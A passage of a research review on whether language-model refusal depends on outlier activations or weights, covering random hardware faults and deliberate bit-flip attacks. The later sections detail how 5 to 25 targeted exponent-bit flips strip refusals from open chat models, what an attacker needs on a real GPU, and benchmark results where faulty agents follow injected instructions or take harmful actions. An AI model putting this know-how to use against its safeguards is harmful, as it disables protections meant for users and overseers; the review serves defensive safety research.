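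Refusal also seems to be spread out in mixture-of-experts models. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested three open models and found that steering individual experts recovered on average only 54% of the effect of steering the whole layer at the same location. They conclude that no single mechanism governs refusal in these models. Their result gives no evidence that refusal depends especially on the few experts that produce massive activations.

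Training also affects how concentrated refusal is. *Mask2Shield* describes a method that blocks the neurons most associated with safety while training the model to refuse harmful requests. This encourages other parts of the network to learn to refuse.

### Few components are not the same as outliers

None of these results shows that refusal depends on outliers, because a component can be decisive for refusal and still have ordinary values. The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues found have modest activity that depends on the request, almost the opposite of a massive activation. Across the seven models, the average size of this activity ranged from about 0.2 to 10 on harmful requests and stayed close to zero on harmless ones.

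Kazemi and colleagues also tested single coordinates of the residual stream, which include the outlier dimensions. The best coordinate gave an attack success rate of 45% on Llama-3.1-8B and 39% on Qwen3-8B, far below the rates for the best neurons. In Qwen3-8B, even the top-ranked coordinates took almost the same range of values on harmful and harmless requests. If one outlier dimension held most of the refusal signal, the best coordinate should have had a much higher success rate.

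This is fairly good evidence against a single decisive outlier dimension in those two models, but it doesn't rule out a group acting together. The test was also designed to find coordinates that change in response to harmful requests, so it could have missed one that refusal depends on but whose value stays constant across requests.

The fluency of damaged models also suggests that the neurons responsible for refusal were not the ones that produce massive activations. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B all collapse without their massive activations, yet their chat versions stayed coherent after losing 0.1% of their MLP activations and around half of their refusals. This evidence is not conclusive, because Raman and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was barely affected when they removed the spike at this same stage, just before the MLP block's final matrix.

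Karamat and Chamon's experiment does not settle whether refusal depends on outlier dimensions. They excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, which would normally exclude a super weight, and they have not yet compared their results with the effect of changing the largest weights. *Tripwire* (2026) warns of the opposite problem in earlier work, which did not separate neurons that matter for safety from neurons that matter for everything. An outlier could appear on a list of safety neurons only because the model can do very little without it.

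### Why a massive activation cannot signal harm

There is also a general reason to doubt that refusal depends on outlier dimensions. A model can refuse selectively only if something inside it differs between harmful and harmless requests. A massive activation is nearly the same for every input, so it can't be what differs.

Most massive activations occur at the first token. Their values there cannot depend on the request that follows, because a token's activations can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In a chat model, the first token is also normally a fixed marker.

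Measurements support the argument. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive activation had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in almost the same direction for inputs from several tasks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the effect on other tokens as a fixed bias, because the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same values to every token's attention output regardless of the text.

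The definition of the refusal direction leads to the same conclusion. The direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, so a coordinate with the same average on both has an entry of zero, even if that average is as large as 1,000.

The argument is much weaker for outlier dimensions, which are large for many tokens and need not be constant. Suppose an outlier dimension averages 60 for harmful requests and 57 for harmless ones, while an ordinary coordinate averages 0.4 and 0.2. Although the outlier is only about 5% higher for harmful requests and the ordinary coordinate is twice as high, the outlier's entry in the refusal direction is the difference of 3, which is 15 times the ordinary coordinate's 0.2. An outlier dimension could therefore make up a large share of the refusal direction even if harmful requests change it by only a small percentage,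 and finding out whether it does requires measurement.

The attention a massive activation receives can also vary even if the activation itself doesn't. *Surgery* (2026), which uses attention sinks to protect models against harmful fine-tuning, measures how differently sinks behave on harmful samples and on refusals. The amount of attention a sink receives could therefore carry some information about harm, but that information would come from the later tokens that attend to it, not from the outlier.

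### Whether refusal needs a constant

Refusal could still depend on a massive activation without getting any information from it. Similarly, a thermostat's fixed set point contains no information about the room's temperature, but the thermostat goes wrong if someone moves it. If refusal relied on a constant in this way, and was more sensitive to changes in it than fluent writing is, damage to an outlier could remove refusal before it impaired fluency.

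The best evidence that models use constants like this comes from Tuomi's *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026). Averaging the stream over ordinary text gives a direction that most tokens share. Tuomi found that this direction acts as a reference that keeps MLP neurons switched off by default. In Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights), removing this component at one layer made strong neuron activity about nine times as common, from roughly 1% of cases to 10%. Removing the same amount along a random direction had an effect 23 to 59 times smaller. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern.

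This could matter because MLP blocks help produce refusal. The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues studied are almost silent on harmless requests. Losing the reference might make them fire at the wrong time, or let the activity of other neurons mask their signal, so the model could refuse too often as easily as too rarely.

Siu and colleagues report that in their four models, MLP blocks generally pushed the residual stream towards the refusal direction on both harmful and harmless requests, while attention blocks adjusted the total according to the content. If so, models have a constant tendency to refuse, and weakening it could lead them to answer some borderline requests.

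However, neither result connects refusal to outliers. Tuomi did not test refusal and excluded the first 16 tokens of each text from the measurements, which is where massive activations usually occur. In Phi-2, the constant direction is largely distinct from the massive activations. In some other models, the two share their largest coordinates, so damage to an outlier there might well disturb the reference. The constant push that Siu and colleagues describe comes from many MLP blocks rather than a single large value.

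For the safety claim to hold, refusal would also have to fail before fluency does. Tuomi's results suggest an intermediate level of damage where this could happen. Removing the constant direction from one layer of Phi-2 raised perplexity by about 64% in a small test on 16 sentences. The added error was more than 20 times as large where the model had been unsure of the next word as where it had been confident. Removing the direction from all the measured layers beyond the first few multiplied perplexity by more than 100. Moderate damage would therefore mostly affect close decisions, which include some refusals but usually not refusals of plainly harmful requests.

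*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites evidence consistent with this, though none of it concerns outliers specifically. The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether it is a refusal. When researchers compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, the refusals that failed were those that had been weakest before compression. The paper also cites studies in which noise in the activations or weights weakened refusals, and one in which random changes to the weights, up to a certain size, did not reduce average safety. These findings suggest that partial damage would erode borderline refusals rather than switch off refusal altogether.

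Outliers can change somewhat without harming general ability. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that partly weakening the influence of massive activations in Qwen3-4B slightly improved its scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, by up to 0.9 points. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found, as Sun and colleagues had, that fixing massive activations at their average values does little harm to perplexity. A model could therefore stay fluent while its refusals weaken, but neither these test scores nor perplexity would show whether that happens.

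### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how much of the refusal direction lies in outlier dimensions, or whether models still refuse when a massive activation weakens. The closest work is by Siu and colleagues, who examined the individual coordinates of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-Small-3.2. Most coordinates were near zero, but one to eight in each model were extreme.

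Using only the largest 10% of the refusal direction's coordinates preserved at most about half of the effect of removing the direction. Preserving nearly all of the effect took about half of the coordinates, more than a thousand in each model. Sun and colleagues found only 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B with the thresholds they used. If the numbers are similar in these four models, outlier dimensions could be only a small part of the dimensions refusal depends on, though possibly an important part.

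The extreme coordinates in this study are the ones that differ most between harmful and harmless requests, not the ones with the largest values. They could still be outlier dimensions, since a small relative change in a very large value produces a large difference. But the study also found evidence against this, because the coordinates where individual blocks wrote their largest values were not concentrated among those that matter most for refusal. This is the closest result to a direct comparison, but it considers each block separately and only at the end of the prompt, so it would miss an outlier dimension that builds up over many blocks and does not cover the first token.

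In Phi-4-mini, removing the refusal direction from every block before the chosen layer lowered scores by 22.4 points on a knowledge test and 28.1 on a mathematics test. Limiting the intervention to selected blocks and about half of the coordinates kept both losses within 2 points and preserved 93% of the effect on refusals. This suggests that the full intervention damaged something that general ability needs but refusal hardly depends on. If that something was an outlier, the result is evidence against the idea that refusal depends on outlier dimensions.

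Some researchers treat outliers and refusal as separate. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing a model's refusals by editing only a small part of its weight matrices, partly to avoid disturbing super weights. The paper assumes that super weights support abilities unrelated to safety, but does not measure this.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) offers slight evidence that the weights most important for safety are not identical to those that multiply large activations. AWQ, a compression method that gives priority to weights that multiply large activations, still harmed safety, while keeping the weights most important for safety at full precision helped. However, the researchers protected between 20% and 60% of all weights, so the two groups could overlap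 a great deal.

It would not be difficult to measure how much of the refusal direction's squared length lies in outlier dimensions. Tuomi did this for the constant direction in Phi-2 and found that the twenty largest outlier dimensions of the last layer accounted for 10–23% of its squared length. They would account for 0.8% if the direction were spread evenly over all coordinates. A figure close to 0.8% for the refusal direction would make outlier dimensions an unlikely place to lose refusals, except through the loss of a constant. A figure as high as Phi-2's would be a good reason to test whether refusal depends on outliers, but would not show that it does.

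## Random hardware faults and the role of outliers

Accidental faults occur at random, so they will almost never hit one of the few indispensable weights. Outliers could still matter, because an outlier activation magnifies errors in all the ordinary weights that multiply it. Researchers have injected millions of random faults into language models, and some of the resulting collapses involve outliers. But only one of the studies below measured harmful behaviour, and it did not examine outliers.

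### Where accidental errors come from

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes two main sources of error. Radiation can flip a bit without damaging the chip, though this is fairly rare at ground level. Chips can also have manufacturing defects or wear out, and may then give wrong results repeatedly, sometimes only when hot or heavily loaded. Running chips at low voltage to save energy also makes errors more likely. When an error changes a result without being detected, engineers call it silent data corruption.

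Error-correcting memory stops many of these errors. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but three or more can get past it. It also can't catch mistakes in the processor's calculations.

The best-known field data come from training runs. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3. The largest version of Llama 3 used about 16,000 graphics processors, so Meta's figure works out at about one known incident per 400 years of operation for a single processor. At that rate, a provider running 100,000 processors would see one every day or two. The true rate is probably higher, since these figures include only the errors that somebody noticed.

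Ma and colleagues also trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. In one experiment, three machines made no errors, while on the worst machine about 3% of the values computed by the attention blocks were wrong. The errors often came in bursts. Most experiments on finished language models simulate only a single error in a random place, so they may not represent defective processors well.

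Simulated errors are usually either memory faults, which change a stored weight, or computation faults, which change an activation. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced an example of each through a model in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. The faulty weight corrupted one coordinate at every token, and the next layer spread the error to all the others. The faulty activation affected only one token at first, and the rescaling before the next block then masked the error.

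### How an outlier magnifies an error

A weight matrix adds up activations times weights, so a fault in one weight changes only one term of the sum:

error in the output = activation × error in the weight

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, use this formula to explain why a single random fault can do so much damage. In OPT-125M, a small model that Meta released in 2022, one activation coordinate reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose a fault changes a weight by 0.5. The output changes by 0.1 if the weight multiplies an activation of 0.2, but by 3 if it multiplies an activation of 6. The weight does not have to be an outlier. The formula covers only the immediate output, and later layers may shrink or amplify the error.

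Liu and Chen tested OPT-125M with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. In each of 500 trials, they flipped each bit with a probability of 0.03%, or roughly 200,000 bits per trial. The model's perplexity, normally about 25, rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst one. They then tested the flipped bits individually in some of the collapsed trials and found flips that could cause a collapse on their own. All the flips they traced were in weights that multiply the same outlier coordinate.

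This is good evidence that an outlier can turn a small error into a collapse, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Liu and Chen traced only representative cases, not all 26. Most errors on the outlier coordinate seem to do little harm. The coordinate is multiplied by about 3,000 weights in a single matrix, so by chance around 60% of trials should have flipped the most significant bit of at least one of them, yet only 5.2% collapsed. So it must also matter which output receives the error.

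The same pattern appears in larger models. Liu and Chen examined one catastrophic bit flip in each of OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each flip was in a weight that multiplies one of the two most extreme of its layer's 768 to 4,096 coordinates. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although three selected cases can't show what share of collapses involve outliers. Their proposed defence, which spreads each outlier over many coordinates, also supports the explanation, because it prevented every collapse in their random-fault tests of four larger models.

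Without that defence, the larger models still survived most trials at the same error rate:

| Model | Flipped bits per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 |

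Even Qwen2.5-7B, the most fragile of the four larger models, collapsed only about once for every 460 million flipped bits. Liu and Chen's error rate was also extreme. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, list typical rates from earlier research of at most about one wrong bit in 100 billion for error-corrected memory in data centres, and one in 100,000 for hardware exposed to radiation. Liu and Chen's rate is 30 million times the data-centre rate and 30 times the radiation rate. At the data-centre rate, a model with seven billion 8-bit weights would contain less than one wrong bit on average, so an accidental collapse of this kind is very unlikely.

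### When the fault creates the outlier

Many models store their weights as floating-point numbers, in which a group of bits called the exponent sets the rough size of the number. A single flip is far more dangerous in these formats than in the 8-bit format that Liu and Chen used, where no flip can change a weight by much more than the size of the largest weight in its group. Sun, Coalson and colleagues point out that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error that large does damage even if the activation it multiplies is tiny. In float16, which has a shorter exponent, the same flip typically multiplies a weight by 65,536.

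The experiments of Sun, Coalson and colleagues suggest that existing outliers matter little when a fault can create an enormous value by itself. They flipped two random bits of one random weight and gave the models grade-school mathematics problems. In 13.28% of cases, the output contained repeated or meaningless tokens. This is close to the 12.5% chance that two random flips in a 16-bit number include the highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit in almost any weight may garble the output, whether or not the weight multiplies an outlier. Most of the garbled outputs came from flips in the top two bits, and none came from flips confined to the bits that set a number's exact digits.

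The effect depends on the model and the format of its weights. Falcon3-7B produced fewer garbled answers than Qwen2.5-7B, and versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly all of their accuracy under the same kind of fault.

Wen and colleagues found a threshold that fits this explanation. They flipped bits in models that write code, at rates from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. Most of the faulty answers were fluent but illogical at rates up to about one in a billion, and all of them were gibberish at higher rates. At one flip per billion bits, a model with seven billion floating-point weights has about seven whose highest exponent bit has flipped. Liu and Chen's 8-bit models usually survived a rate 300,000 times higher.

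For accidental faults, then, the number format seems to matter much more than the outliers a model already has, and protecting those outliers would not prevent such failures.

### What random faults do to a model's answers

Sun, Coalson and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, one per answer, into models working on nine sets of tasks. Performance fell by 2.28% on average, and the largest fall was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with memory faults. In most of the conditions they examined closely, more than half of the wrong answers were fluent rather than garbled and contained an incorrect fact or step. Performance fell about twice as much on tasks that required the model to write an answer as on multiple-choice questions, because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the answer.

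The study measured accuracy and text quality, not refusal or harmful output. It may also overstate the danger from memory faults on hardware with error-correcting memory. The researchers chose two-bit errors because this memory can't repair them, but the usual kind can still detect them, so the system could raise an alarm before the model gave many wrong answers.

The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits at different stages of an answer in three models on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any task. On multiple-choice questions, computation faults did the most harm while the model was producing the first token of its answer. On one set of yes-or-no questions, such faults reduced the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini from 84.0% to 79.4%. Faults at later tokens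 made no difference, because the model had already given its answer.

Refusals also depend largely on the first few tokens, so a computation fault while the model is generating them may be one of the more likely ways for an accident to turn a refusal into compliance. Such a fault would normally affect only one reply. Huang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether faults have this effect on refusals.

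Huang and colleagues also found that errors in the early and middle layers tended to fade as later layers processed them, while errors in the last three or four layers did more harm. Within the last layer, the most fragile component was the MLP block's final matrix. They think this is because the matrix compresses many values into fewer, which concentrates the error. They do not attribute the fragility to outliers, although super weights are in the same kind of matrix, usually in early layers.

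In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in individual GPU instructions. This method can reproduce failures that changing a weight can't, such as a corrupted memory address. In six small models, a single fault disrupted 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults disrupted 85.6%. Many of these disruptions were crashes, which are easy to notice and cannot produce a harmful answer.

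Chai and colleagues examined 200 silent errors and traced 89% to wrong numbers, often enormous ones, and 11% to wrong addresses. In one example, a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷. They counted any changed token as an error, even if the answer was correct, and did not measure refusal.

Wen and colleagues examined how answers fail, but they did not test refusal either. They sorted faulty answers into gibberish, unexpected changes of language, faulty logic and answers that stop too early. On competition mathematics, faulty logic was the most common failure at low error rates and gibberish at high ones, with the other two appearing in between. The results for the lowest rates need some caution because, at one flipped bit in a trillion, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains only 0.1 flipped bits on average, so most trials would contain no fault. Many of the illogical answers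 at that rate could be mistakes the model would have made anyway.

### Corruption during training

A fault during training can change the finished model's weights. In small Llama-style models, Altenbernd and colleagues found that only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Many other runs drifted towards different weights while their loss stayed normal. Ma and colleagues saw similar drift on their faulty machines. Models they fine-tuned on most of these machines performed about as well as usual, but on some machines the loss suddenly jumped, which sometimes ruined the model.

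Errors with a small immediate effect on training can have a larger lasting one. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two small models during training. Errors in the values that attention uses to match tokens raised the loss only modestly at first, but made the largest difference by the end. Errors in MLP blocks caused bigger jumps that mostly faded.

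In principle, a fault during safety training could therefore weaken refusals without an obvious change in the loss. None of these three studies tested this. A training fault is probably easier to manage than a fault in a deployed model, because developers can test the finished model before release and would detect weakened refusals whatever the cause.

### A test of harmful behaviour

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, directly measured how random faults affect the safety of agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In each of more than 4,300 faulty runs, they flipped two random bits in one random weight of a model with 27 or 30 billion weights.

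Two of their three benchmarks measure safety. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Agentic Misalignment puts the agent in situations where it has to make consequential decisions and records whether it takes a harmful action. The table shows the results without and with faults:

| Model | Successful prompt injections | Harmful actions |
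|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

On average, random faults hardly changed how often prompt injections succeeded. This result is fairly trustworthy because the comparison included only pairs of runs where the agent completed the user's task correctly, so collapsed models could not distort it. The results for harmful actions are harder to interpret. Their rate rose by about nine points for one model and fell slightly for the other two. The researchers call for more rigorous statistics to separate effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

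An average can hide individual faults that matter. Rubey and colleagues took one random fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to obey an injected instruction, and tested the damaged model on all the AgentDojo samples. Prompt injections succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the undamaged model, while the share of user tasks completed was about the same (58.0%, compared with 56.0%). On tasks involving the messaging service Slack, the injection success rate rose from 57% to 92%.

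So a random fault can leave a model just as useful but less safe. How often this happens is unknown, because the researchers picked this fault after it had caused a failure. If such faults were common, the average success rate should have risen too, unless other faults reduced it by a similar amount. Obeying hidden instructions is different from answering a user's harmful request, and the study did not test ordinary refusals. It also did not check whether the faulty weight multiplied an outlier or had become one.

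Most of the serious failures were less subtle. In 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty runs on AgentDojo, depending on the model, the agent repeated a single token until it reached its output limit and never recovered. Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed command by detecting that it had failed and trying again. A few faults produced fluent, well-formed actions that were wrong, such as an unjustified change to a transaction.

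### Whether an accident could leave a model fluent but unsafe

A random hardware fault could make a model less likely to refuse while leaving it fluent, but this is probably rare, and there is little reason to expect outliers to be the cause. The most damaging errors in these experiments usually produced gibberish or a crash. Smaller errors left most answers unchanged and made some wrong. A fault that removed refusal would have to be large enough to change the model's behaviour on many harmful requests, but small or specific enough to leave its other abilities intact.

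The failures that Liu and Chen traced to outliers do not meet that condition. Each of the three single-bit flips they examined in detail raised perplexity into the thousands or higher, which means the model had collapsed. However, they looked only for trials in which perplexity exceeded 100, so they would have missed a fault that weakened refusal but left perplexity almost normal. The amplification formula allows for such faults. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the second-highest bit causes half the error of flipping the highest, the next bit a quarter, and so on. Some of these smaller errors on an outlier coordinate might only partly damage the model, and the most likely effect on safety would be that it stopped refusing some borderline requests.

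Accidents are also unlikely to hit the components that refusal is known to depend on. Kazemi and colleagues could suppress most refusals in Llama-3.1-8B by changing the activity of one neuron. About 12,000 of the model's eight billion weights feed into or out of that neuron, so a random weight fault has roughly a one in 650,000 chance of hitting any of them, and it would alter only one. Corrupting other weights might also weaken refusal, as the fault that Rubey and colleagues found suggests for prompt injection, but there would have to be far more than 12,000 such weights to make an accident likely.

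The harm would also depend on who was using the damaged model. A memory fault normally affects one running copy, and only until someone reloads it. With a chatbot, a user would have to send that copy a harmful request before then, probably without knowing that its refusals had weakened. An agent that reads emails or web pages is more exposed, because attackers can plant the same hidden instructions in many places and wait for one of them to work.

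## Deliberate bit flips aimed at refusal

Random faults almost never hit the weights that refusal depends on, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip can target them. Coalson and colleagues found small sets of flips that make ten open models stop refusing while leaving them otherwise largely intact. This is the best evidence that changing a few weights can remove refusal. However, most of the weights they changed were probably very small before the attack, so the results provide little evidence about the outliers already present in an unmodified model.

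### Why one bit can matter

Coalson and colleagues mainly tested models that store their weights in float16, which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction (the exact digits). They give the example of a weight of about −0.11, which the computer stores as

−1.75 × 2⁻⁴ ≈ −0.109

Flipping a fraction bit might change 1.75 to 1.875, and the weight becomes about −0.117. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, and the weight becomes

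−1.75 × 2¹² = −7,168

Flipping the second-highest exponent bit is less drastic and changes a weight by a factor of 256. A flip in the exponent enlarges the weight if the bit was 0 and shrinks it if the bit was 1.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed on a real graphics processor (GPU) that the damage from a bit flip depends on which bit is flipped. It tested five image-recognition models, whose accuracy averaged 71.3% before the flips. Flips in the highest exponent bit reduced this to about 0.1% in the worst of 50 attempts per model, while flips in two of the fraction bits left it at 71.2%.

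The pattern also holds for activations. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines the cache in which a language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. The values were in bfloat16, and flips in 13 of the 16 bits, all except the three highest exponent bits, caused a collapse less than 1% of the time.

### Removing refusal with 5 to 25 flips

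Coalson and colleagues tested chat models from five families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on 159 harmful requests. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The unmodified models had an average attack success rate of 9.1%. After 5 to 25 flips per model, the average was 89.6%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 80.5% to 98.1%. Average accuracy on a set of general tests fell by only 2.3 percentage points, from 61.6%. The table shows six of the ten models:

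| Model | Flips | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 5 | 12.0% → 94.3% | −1.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25 | 1.3% → 86.8% | −1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 6.3% → 86.8% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 18 | 8.2% → 98.1% | −2.6 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 13 | 8.2% → 86.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 25 | 9.4% → 80.5% | −4.1 |

Some losses were larger than the average. Scores on grade-school mathematics fell by 5.6 points on average and by 12.0 in Llama-2-13B. Even so, these models lost their refusals without collapsing, as the safety claim requires.

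A comparison with a simpler attack supports this reading. Coalson and colleagues adapted an older method designed for image models, which reached an average attack success rate of 67.3%. But it lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, and many of the answers only repeated words such as "sure". The classifier marked many of these answers as harmful, so the 67.3% is probably too high. The researchers found that the main attack rarely produced such repetitive answers, and that the ones it did produce also contained harmful content.

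They also compared the attack with a much larger edit that removes the refusal direction from the model's weights. That edit averaged 79.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it changed between 0.7 and 23.4 billion weights per model. The attack changes far fewer weights but does slightly more damage to a model's other abilities, possibly because each change has to be so large.

Larger models were not clearly harder to attack. How developers trained the models to refuse may have made a small difference. The three Vicuna models, which had learned only from worked examples, needed 5 to 20 bit flips, while the other seven, which had also been trained on preferences, needed 13 to 25. These ranges overlap, and the model families differ in other ways too.

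In some models, the effect built up over many flips. The attack success rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 1.3% to 62.9% after ten flips, with a sudden increase at the sixth, then rose more slowly to 86.8% after 25. Refusal in this model does not seem to depend on any single one of the changed weights. Vicuna-7B-v1.3 reached its highest rate after only five flips.

### What the attacker needs

The results above come from simulations that assume an attacker can flip any bit, but far fewer bits can be flipped in real memory. Coalson and colleagues also carried out the whole attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They could flip only ten bits in the parts of the memory they tested, and only two of those were useful.

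Those two were enough to raise the attack success rate to between 69.2% and 91.2% in five models, one from each family, after 19 to 25 weight changes. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average, and the largest drop was 6.0 points in Llama-3-8B.

The attack relied on a shared GPU, known weights, memory without error correction and particular memory-management software, but the attacker needed only an ordinary user's permissions. Choosing 25 bits in a model with seven billion weights took about nine days on one GPU, although an attacker can do this in advance on their own copy of the model.

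Knowing the weights is a realistic assumption for open models. To find out whether it is necessary, Coalson and colleagues chose flips using one model and applied them to another:

| Flips chosen using | Applied to | Attack success rate | Rate without any flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B before preference training | Tulu-3-8B | 70.4% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Llama-2-7B | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 19.5% | 18.2% |
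| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | 16.4% | 13.8% |

The flips transferred only between models that came from the same pretrained model, and made almost no difference in the other two pairs. An attacker would therefore probably need the weights of the target or of a close relative, which makes the attack much harder against a proprietary model with no public relatives. *Invisible Hands* (2025) presents a bit-flip attack for steering language models without knowing their weights, but steering a model is not necessarily the same as removing its refusals.

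The successful transfers also suggest that the sensitive positions partly date from before the model learned to refuse. The same was true of the neurons that Kazemi and colleagues found.

### Whether the flips strike existing outliers

Coalson and colleagues do not report whether the weights they changed were already outliers, but this can be partly inferred from the number format. In the simulated attacks, 31.5% of the flips were in the highest exponent bit and 64% were in the second-highest, and every flip turned a 0 into a 1. In float16, the second-highest exponent bit is 0 only if the weight's magnitude is below about 0.008 or is at least 2. Weights as large as 2 are very rare. For example, the largest weight that Subramanian and colleagues found in OLMo-1B was 0.83. So nearly all of the flips in the second-highest bit, and therefore most of the flips overall, must have changed very small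 weights.

These flips could turn an ordinary weight into a new outlier. Multiplying a weight of 0.005 by 256 gives 1.28, slightly more than the largest weight that Subramanian and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A flip in the highest exponent bit, where all of the flips on the real GPU occurred, would turn 0.005 into about 328.

The attack by Coalson and colleagues favoured enlarging weights partly by design. To save time, they considered only flips that turn a 0 into a 1, which rules out shrinking a weight by clearing one of its exponent bits. Their main experiments therefore could not test whether shrinking an existing outlier makes a model stop refusing. In a separate analysis of Llama-2-7B, they ranked flips in all 16 bits, and more than 94% of the most effective ones were in the three highest exponent bits. This is evidence that the attack needs large changes, but not that it needs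 to change existing outliers.

The changed weights don't have to be extreme either. A version of the attack designed to keep weights within the original range of their layer still worked fairly well. Limiting every weight to that range undid most of the original attack, which suggests that many of its flips had pushed weights outside the range.

The types and locations of the weights that the attack changed also give little sign of overlap with super weights, which are in MLP blocks, usually in early layers. Value-projection matrices, which determine what information tokens pass to one another in an attention block, accounted for 28.5% of the flips, although they are only one of the seven main kinds of matrix in each layer. In Llama-2-7B, the first third of the layers contained less than a quarter of the most effective flips in most rounds of the search.

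Existing outlier activations could still have magnified the changes, as they did in Liu and Chen's random-fault tests, but Coalson and colleagues did not report which activations the flipped weights multiplied.

Unexpectedly, activations for harmful requests in Vicuna-13B-v1.5 pointed along the refusal direction about as strongly after the attack as before it. In Qwen2-7B, harmful and harmless requests still formed separate groups in the last layer. The models seem to have kept much of the signal that normally leads to a refusal, but answered anyway. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips strengthen the activations that lead a model to respond, which would fit the large share of value-projection matrices among the attack's targets. The evidence comes from a few models and does not establish the mechanism.

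If this explanation is right, measuring how much of the refusal direction lies in outlier dimensions would not reveal every weak point, because a change can stop a model from refusing while leaving the direction mostly intact.

### Models stored in fewer bits

Coalson and colleagues also tested an 8-bit integer version of Vicuna-7B-v1.3. The attack success rate was 36.5%, compared with 89.3–93.1% for versions in three floating-point formats.

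Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, compared three models in four formats. They simulated up to 150 flips in software and did not attack real memory. The table shows attack success rates with no flips, after 25 flips and after 150:

| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 13.2% → 86.8% → 84.9% | 4.4% → 79.2% → 93.1% | 5.7% → 91.8% → 86.8% |
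| 8-bit floating point | 14.5% → 13.2% → 57.2% | 3.8% → 3.1% → 1.3% | 5.0% → 17.0% → 66.7% |
| 8-bit integer | 17.6% → 51.6% → 86.2% | 5.0% → 25.8% → 74.2% | 5.7% → 32.1% → 79.9% |
| 4-bit integer | 16.4% → 84.3% → 84.9% | 6.3% → 41.5% → 84.9% | 8.2% → 80.5% → 81.1% |

The 16-bit results are similar to those of Coalson and colleagues, although the methods differed somewhat. The 8-bit floating-point format was the most resistant, and Llama-3-8B never lost its refusals in that format. According to the paper's summary, models in this format stayed below 65%, but Phi-4-mini reached 66.7%. The 8-bit integer models kept refusing for longer than the 16-bit ones but eventually lost most of their refusals. The 4-bit models were no safer than the 16-bit ones after 150 flips, so using fewer bits does not in itself protect a model.

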